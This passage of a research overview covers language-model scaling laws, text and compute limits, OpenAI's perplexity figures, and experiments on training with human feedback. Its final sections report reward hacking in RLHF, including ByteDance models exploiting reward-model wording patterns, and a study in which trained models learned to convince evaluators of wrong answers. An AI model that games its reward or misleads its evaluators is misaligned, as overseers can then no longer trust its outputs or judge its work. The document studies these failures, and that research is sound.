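Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Researchers call these two terms reducible because more parameters and more data shrink them.

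Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Researchers first used such formulas to argue for larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised developers to use extra compute mostly to add parameters. With ten times as much compute, developers would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

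Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how the earlier team had measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every run and took some readings partway through, although a run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for the bias towards large models with short training. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

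However, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a plot in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fit had stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Their constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected constants agree with 20. In the corrected formula, the ideal predictor's loss $E$ is 1.8172, the constants for parameters are $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$, and those for data are $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

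The table applies the corrected formula to Gopher, to Chinchilla and to four ways of enlarging Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
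| Ten times the tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| Both 3.2 times larger | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| Both ten times larger | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Chinchilla's two reducible loss terms, one for parameters and one for data, are each about 0.08. Multiplying either input by ten removes a little over half of its term and leaves the other unchanged. With ten times the compute, enlarging both inputs equally is the best of the three options. Gopher's problem is also clear, since its data term is more than twice its parameter term.

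The formula therefore doesn't establish parameters or data as the limit on pretraining in general, because the limit depends on which resource is scarce. A developer with plenty of text but few chips will run out of compute first, while one with plenty of chips will eventually run out of text and gain less and less from larger models. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers often train a smaller model on many more tokens than this ratio suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users.

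This formula treats all tokens as equal and holds the training recipe fixed, which limits everything calculated from it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other researchers who found that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a small-scale study of the recipes and datasets that open developers used from 2019 to 2025, which credits the datasets with most of the progress. Better data could thus improve a model at the same $N$, $D$ and compute.

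The formula's other limitation is that it adds the two terms. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which they interact. On one large collection of training runs, this version's error was about a third of the additive formula's when predicting models larger than those used for the fit, and less than half when predicting longer training. When both were fitted to the full collection, they were almost equally accurate on the most distant predictions. Calculations that go far beyond the experiments, including several below, are only rough guides.

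### Parameters and the brain

People who think current models are too small often compare them with the human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A synapse resembles a parameter in that its strength changes with learning.

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders estimate them. In April 2026 Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI published a method that tests how well a model recalls obscure facts, such as names and dates. A model can't work these out from general principles, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. Li measured how many such facts 89 open models of known size could recall, fitted a line, and used it to estimate the size of closed models. Thompson, who catalogues language models, reports Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from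 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is about 5.3 trillion. A critical essay, *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show…*, agrees that the method predicts size better than standard benchmarks do, but argues that the relationship between recall and size is weaker than claimed.

If one synapse counts as one parameter, GPT-5.5 is about a tenth the size of a brain, or anywhere from a thirtieth to more than a quarter across the whole interval. The comparison is loose because a synapse is a living structure with changing chemistry, and one number may not capture what it does. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

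If the corrected formula held at this size, closing the gap would reduce prediction error only slightly. Growing from 9.7 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would lower the parameter term from 0.015 to 0.007. But the largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, and small differences in prediction error may greatly affect what a model can do.

The best-known forecast based on such comparisons is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This term is defined by effects, unlike AGI as this reference uses it. One anchor was the computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations (roughly 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds). The highest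 was the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Others started with a network comparable to the brain and used scaling trends to estimate the training it would need. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a median date of around 2050, then revised it to about 2040 in 2022.

Developers have already passed the lowest anchor. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the computation a human brain performs while growing up. This shows that matching the brain's lifetime computation is not enough with current methods. It doesn't refute Cotra, who expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains and allowed for that. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast also depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

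Recent model sizes fit poorly with a simple account based on parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Both were much smaller than GPT-4, which they replaced at the frontier. Li's estimates indicate that sizes have since grown again, so the episode shows only that developers could make better models for a while without making them bigger.

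### The stock of human text

The data account depends on how much text exists and how quickly developers are using it up. The most thorough estimate is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion web pages (range 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens (range 130 to 2,100 trillion).

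Estimating the effective stock from this raw stock takes two adjustments. Much web text is repetitive or poor, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that a developer could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without significantly harming the model. Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. Repetition gives diminishing returns, but they assumed that it could make the stock worth three to five times its size. These adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives 300 trillion, which is well within the uncertainty.

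In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would take about four years to grow 40-fold and match the stock of 400 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore gave 2028 as the median date for using up the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032, and said it could happen sooner if developers trained small models for much longer than usual.

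This forecast replaced an earlier one that proved too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* had predicted that high-quality text would run out in about 2024. At that time, many researchers counted only books, news, scientific papers and similar sources as high quality. Others then found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections, so the usable stock grew.

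In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI kept the estimate of between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text and still expected training runs to use that much before 2030. But it did not expect this limit to stop progress. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more if models learn as much from them as from text, which is uncertain. Models can also generate training text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year.

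Generated text helps only if something separates the good from the bad, as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argued about the data wall. With an automatic check, a small amount of human data can yield far more training text. In the 2025 report's example, DeepSeek's R1 model learned to reason by generating trillions of tokens of practice from problems with checkable answers, which totalled an estimated few tens of millions of tokens.

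The scaling law suggests that running out of text would slow pretraining only gradually. At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 20 trillion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train. With twice that compute, 10²⁹ operations, the 20-to-1 rule would call for 29 trillion parameters and 580 trillion tokens, more than the available stock of text. If a developer instead used that compute to train a model with 42 trillion parameters on the 400 trillion available tokens, the formula predicts almost exactly the same loss.

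Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is too imprecise to show whether either of these models would be close to the lowest possible loss. By its point estimates, each would have only about 0.018 of reducible loss left, compared with Chinchilla's 0.157, so further pretraining could improve it very little. But the standard error on $E$, the loss of an ideal predictor, is 0.03, which is larger than the estimated 0.018.

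### How much data a person needs

People learn from far less text than the web contains. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is 50,000 times as many at 10 trillion and a million times as many at 200 trillion.

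The difference is in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Supporters of the parameter account could attribute it to model size, because Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer examples. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might then learn from as little data as a person does.

Patel replies with a calculation from the scaling law. Even infinitely many parameters could remove only the parameter term. The data term could then grow by the same amount without changing the total loss, which Patel estimates would reduce the data needed by about a factor of ten. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's data term could rise from 0.075 to 0.157, which cuts the required text from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 190 billion, a factor of 7.4. That is still nearly a thousand times a person's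 200 million tokens. The saving is about the same for a model of any size trained with an optimal split of compute between parameters and data.

The exact factor depends on the additive form of the law, which *Skaling* gives reasons to doubt. The older formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in which parameters and data interact, also implies a limited saving, so that general conclusion is more reliable than the exact factor. Adding more parameters of the current kind would probably not let models learn from as little text as people do. This is evidence against the strongest parameter account and is consistent with a ceiling set by the learning mechanism, though a better training recipe might also close the gap.

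One objection is that the comparison ignores evolution, which prepared the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. Patel answers that the genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is too small to contain a trained network, but it could contain a good learning procedure, including the goals that guide learning. On an account based on missing mechanisms, this is the kind of thing current AI lacks.

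Another objection is that people also see, touch and smell. Patel thinks counting this input might raise a childhood's data to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of it and are as intelligent as anyone else. This is a fair reply about any single sense, though nobody grows up without any senses, and a blind child still gets a great deal of non-verbal experience.

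The ratio also exaggerates the difference, because a model and a person don't learn the same things. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, most programming libraries and a huge number of facts, and no one could learn all of that from 200 million tokens. A fairer test would measure how much training it takes to learn one new skill. Patel argues that models do poorly by that measure too. Developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking criteria, and the training algorithm may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, where a student would try once or twice.

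Driving is a popular example. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, contrasts the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires for a licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions more in simulation. Waymo's cars are not language models, and the figures don't show how many miles they needed, because they also drive to carry passengers and the company holds them to a high standard of safety.

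Poor sample efficiency rules out AGI only if AGI requires learning from few examples. Patel points out that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so an inefficient learner can still match people at common kinds of work. It has more trouble with work for which no one can prepare training data in advance. A new employee, for example, spends months learning how a particular company operates from a few examples that exist nowhere else. If the full range of human cognitive tasks includes this kind of learning, as it seems it should, AGI has to match human sample efficiency too.

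### Training runs to 2030

Of the three inputs, compute has the best-documented growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *AI in 2030* projects runs of 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, 200 times as many as Grok 4 took. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have taken over 3,000 years to complete a run of that size. These figures cover all training, including post-training.

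Power may be the hardest limit to overcome. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the biggest power stations produce. The same group's 2024 study found that planned data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A developer could also spread one run over several sites, which could provide 2 to 45 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's account of that study.

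The supply of chips allows somewhat more growth. The 2024 study projected that by 2030 factories could make the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips for AI training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, *AI in 2030* estimates that installed capacity is growing 2.3 times a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs is growing four to five times a year. In 2025 a single frontier run occupied about 2.5% of all installed capacity. If that share doubled every year, as these rates roughly imply, it would reach 40% in four years, and the trend could not continue much longer.

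Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which collects the group's findings up to November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal OpenAI forecast that its compute will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. Once these companies hold most of the supply, their growth has to slow to the industry's rate.

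The third limit is money. *AI in 2030* estimates that a cluster for the largest models of 2030 will cost about $200 billion. The big cloud companies together already spend more than that. The June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* projected their capital spending at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Investors will keep paying only if revenue grows too. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion. Anthropic's had more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

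Developers do not always scale as far as these projections allow. Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of its predecessor. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that it used less compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, and post-training could improve the model with less compute.

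These measurements don't give a date for AGI. *AI in 2030* defines general intelligence as the ability to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, and says that compute trends can't predict when it will arrive. Trends can predict progress on tasks where models already improve with scale, but on some tasks models show no improvement until they suddenly get better. In September 2025, its example of such a task was proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. Models were doing this within about a year.

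### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Developers used to keep the loss of their frontier models secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss defined above. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

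| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent upgrade | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
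| Still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The probabilities in the third column are calculated from the values in the second, assuming natural logarithms. None of these numbers can be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97, because code is more predictable than ordinary text and the models divide text into tokens differently.

Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that later training draws it out. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year. When it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began getting solutions one after another. This supports a broad scale account, in which better pretraining leads to new abilities. It is weaker evidence that compute alone is responsible, because Pachocki attributes the rapid fall in loss during 2026 to long-term research as well as investment in compute.

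Loss is supposed to track intelligence, but it does so less well in the middle of the record. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, and Mowshowitz credits post-training and the shift to reasoning models for nearly all of the improvement. The loss began to fall substantially only with GPT-5.3.

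The flat stretch itself is in doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the test sample is small. One comparison between companies is sound, because Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokens. The model got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

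### Why lower prediction error does not show general intelligence

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a new model gives the correct step a probability of 90%, up from 1%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045. Making every token 0.45% more probable, for instance by learning the formatting habits of OpenAI's programmers, would lower the loss by the same amount. The same fall in loss can therefore reflect an important new ability or almost no gain in ability.

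The loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Given the first half of a mistaken proof, a perfect predictor continues the mistake. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind similarly warn that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Prediction can still teach more than imitation, because a model may have to work out a correct proof to predict its last line. Low loss makes it more plausible that a model has such abilities, but researchers still have to test for them directly.

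Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its log-perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest loss possible on the test code. He also concedes that nobody could say in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so he offers no prediction for the range from 0.68 to 0.70. Without such predictions, the measure cannot show which score would correspond to AGI, or whether any score would.

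The link between loss and ability could also be partly coincidental. Mowshowitz notes that everything about frontier models has been improving at once, so a new mathematical ability will follow a lower loss whether or not the loss caused it. OpenAI's recent models had both better pretraining and more reinforcement learning than their predecessors. To separate their effects, a developer would have to give identical post-training to base models with different losses and compare the results. Pachocki's essay contains no such experiment.

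Finally, researchers measure loss with the model's parameters held fixed, so loss doesn't measure whether a model can keep learning. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game over repeated attempts. The systems struggled to improve, even though models of that generation predict text far better than the first ChatGPT did.

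## Experiments on training with human preferences

Researchers measure what human feedback adds to a base model by comparing the model's abilities before and after training it on people's preferences. Most of these experiments show modest gains that level off early. Limits in the raters' own judgment could explain this pattern, but so could a reward model that predicts their preferences poorly or a mistake in the training setup.

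*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classifies a problem as tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and as fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The survey counts carelessness among raters as tractable and their inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. It cites an experiment in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with unlimited time. Not every fundamental problem is a ceiling, because some only make progress slower or more expensive.

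### Preferred answers and exam scores

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3, but the two models differed in both size and training. Ouyang and colleagues found that when both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the RLHF model 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. A short prompt cannot teach a network much about the world, so part of RLHF's advantage probably came from learning what kind of answer people wanted.

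Some of the changes look more like changes in ability. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. But RLHF also made the model worse at some reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing more pretraining text into the RLHF stage, and raters liked the resulting model just as much. The loss therefore came mostly from the training setup, which could be fixed.

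OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares ability more directly, using the same multiple-choice exams for GPT-4's base model and the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, with scores rising on some exams and falling on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

Raters can strongly prefer a model that does no better in exams. Suppose, for example, that a base model knows the answers to 74% of questions but, in ordinary conversation, clearly states what it knows only a third of the time and otherwise rambles. Raters then see a useful answer to about 25% of their questions. If RLHF teaches the model to answer clearly every time, that figure rises to 74%. A multiple-choice exam shows no change, because it makes both models pick a letter. Raters may also prefer a model that neither knows more nor answers more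 clearly, because they may reward a confident tone or a longer answer.

The GPT-4 result fits the base-model ceiling, since the model did about as well on exams after training on human feedback as it did after pretraining alone. The result does not test the rater ceiling. OpenAI did no training aimed at these exams and did not publish how much human feedback it used, so nobody outside the company can tell whether more feedback, or feedback from experts in the exam subjects, would have raised the scores.

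### Returns to larger models and more feedback

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this more systematically, with over 20 models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The reward models learned from human preferences between chat answers and from labels marking mathematics and programming answers as right or wrong, so the results concern a mixture of human feedback and checked answers. The table gives scores for the 9-billion-parameter language model, which wrote four answers to each training prompt.

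| Benchmark | Before RLHF | With a 9-billion reward model | With a 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

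The larger reward model improved reasoning but not broad knowledge. With that model, having the language model write 16 answers per prompt instead of four raised the average score by only another 0.1 points. Using more prompts also made little difference. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward score kept rising, while most benchmark scores improved quickly and then levelled off.

Larger language models gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain in mathematics, science and programming fell from 4.4 points for the smallest language model to 1.9 for the largest. A rater ceiling would explain this, because a stronger model starts closer to the best work its judge can recognise. Another possible explanation is that a stronger model has already solved the easier problems, so each further point is harder to gain under any kind of training.

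Hou and colleagues also found signs that their training had not reached the limit set by the reward model. Training the language model against the reward model raised scores much less than using the reward model to pick the best of several answers from the untrained language model. The reward model could therefore identify better answers than the language model had learned to give. The reward models also kept improving as their training data covered more mathematics questions. Both shortfalls are tractable in Casper and colleagues' sense.

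The human-preference part of the data scaled worst. On AlignBench, used to measure the quality of general conversation, language models did better with the small reward model than with the large one. Hou and colleagues suggest the large one had fitted noise in people's choices.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward score that rises while benchmark scores stay flat is an early sign of reward over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this problem develops over the whole of training. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its "gold" score as true quality.

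The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each reward model, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. At each stage they compared the smaller reward model's score with the gold score.

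Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective.) For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

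Random noise in the reward model would not by itself make quality fall. Suppose that the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average then has a gold score that is, on average, one point above average. Selecting harder for the reward model's score still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises that score. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the language model will then write far too much.

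Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, as in Hou and colleagues' later results, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty did not raise the peak and had only the same effect as stopping training earlier.

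The peak is therefore a limit of a particular reward model, and it moves when a developer trains a better one. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new comparisons should also help. If a developer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$, up to some maximum number of rounds. Casper and colleagues class this kind of exploitation as fundamental because no reward model is perfect, but developers could still postpone it repeatedly. The experiment doesn't test the rater ceiling, since the gold model was right by definition.

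Later work found the same overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

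Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their simplified model, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain in average quality is then at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

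where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons can identify the best of at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve lies only slightly further out each time the number of draws doubles. If $K$ is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Another 40% would take about a trillion.

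To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, even when random errors reversed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted far worse, though plain logarithmic growth fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training one.

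Under this rule the gains never stop, but collecting more comparisons soon becomes a very expensive way to get them. The theory also assumes that the quality of one answer can't be used to predict the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, and Gao and colleagues' larger ones learned more from the same comparisons. Better reward models may therefore bring gains that more comparisons alone would not.

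### Reward hacking and lost diversity at ByteDance

Industrial training has had the same problems. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at ByteDance to improve RLHF by adding five million prompts to the original one million. The models, of about 25 and 150 billion parameters, were trained with automatic checks on some tasks and learned reward models on the rest. The extra prompts brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

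The reward model rated about 90% of the answers to the new prompts above a reference answer, but many were worse. The language model had learned patterns of wording that scored highly, and the highest-scoring answers tended to be the most distorted.

The other obstacle was that the model's answers became more alike. Shen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF helps models handle unfamiliar inputs better than imitating human answers does, but makes their output much less varied. The RLHF objective itself favors less variety, because its optimum concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers.

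Lost variety can hold back later learning, because reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's own attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, 64 attempts will include a solution about 96% of the time. If the attempts are nearly identical, 64 are little more likely to include a solution than one, so training will usually have no success to reinforce. Casper and colleagues nevertheless class the problem as tractable, and they point out that less variety is sometimes good. An assistant that is 90% sure of something should say "probably" every time, not "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. But they also note that GPT-4's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy less well after RLHF.

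Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, reasoning that a model would find these hardest to exploit, and they started training with programming and mathematics. Together the changes raised overall test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Creative writing answers stayed more varied than before, while mathematics and programming answers became less varied. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse.

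The choice of reward also affected how long training remained useful. On tasks where the reward model had no correct answer to refer to, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. Where it could compare the model's answer with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. With fully automatic checks, they rose throughout training. These results are consistent with the reward being the bottleneck, but the tasks also differed, and creative writing may be harder to improve than code.

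These remedies rely partly on automatic checks, so they support the case for mixed training more than the case for RLHF itself. They also improved on a form of RLHF that fell far short of what a good enough reward would allow. Shen and colleagues observed that it did only about as well as taking the best of five answers from the model before reinforcement learning. Selecting the best of five corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.8 nats, compared with the 6.2 needed to make a one-in-a-million answer appear half the time.

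### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters are wrong, which the experiments above did not. It used questions whose answers the experimenters knew but which evaluators found hard to check in the time they had. If raters' judgment is a ceiling, training in this setting should make answers more convincing but not more correct.

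Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second, a model wrote programs and received a reward for passing the two easiest unit tests. This is really RLVR with a weak checker. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

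People then judged the results without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
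| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in accepted errors does not come from comparing different problems. Evaluators did not reduce their effort either, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

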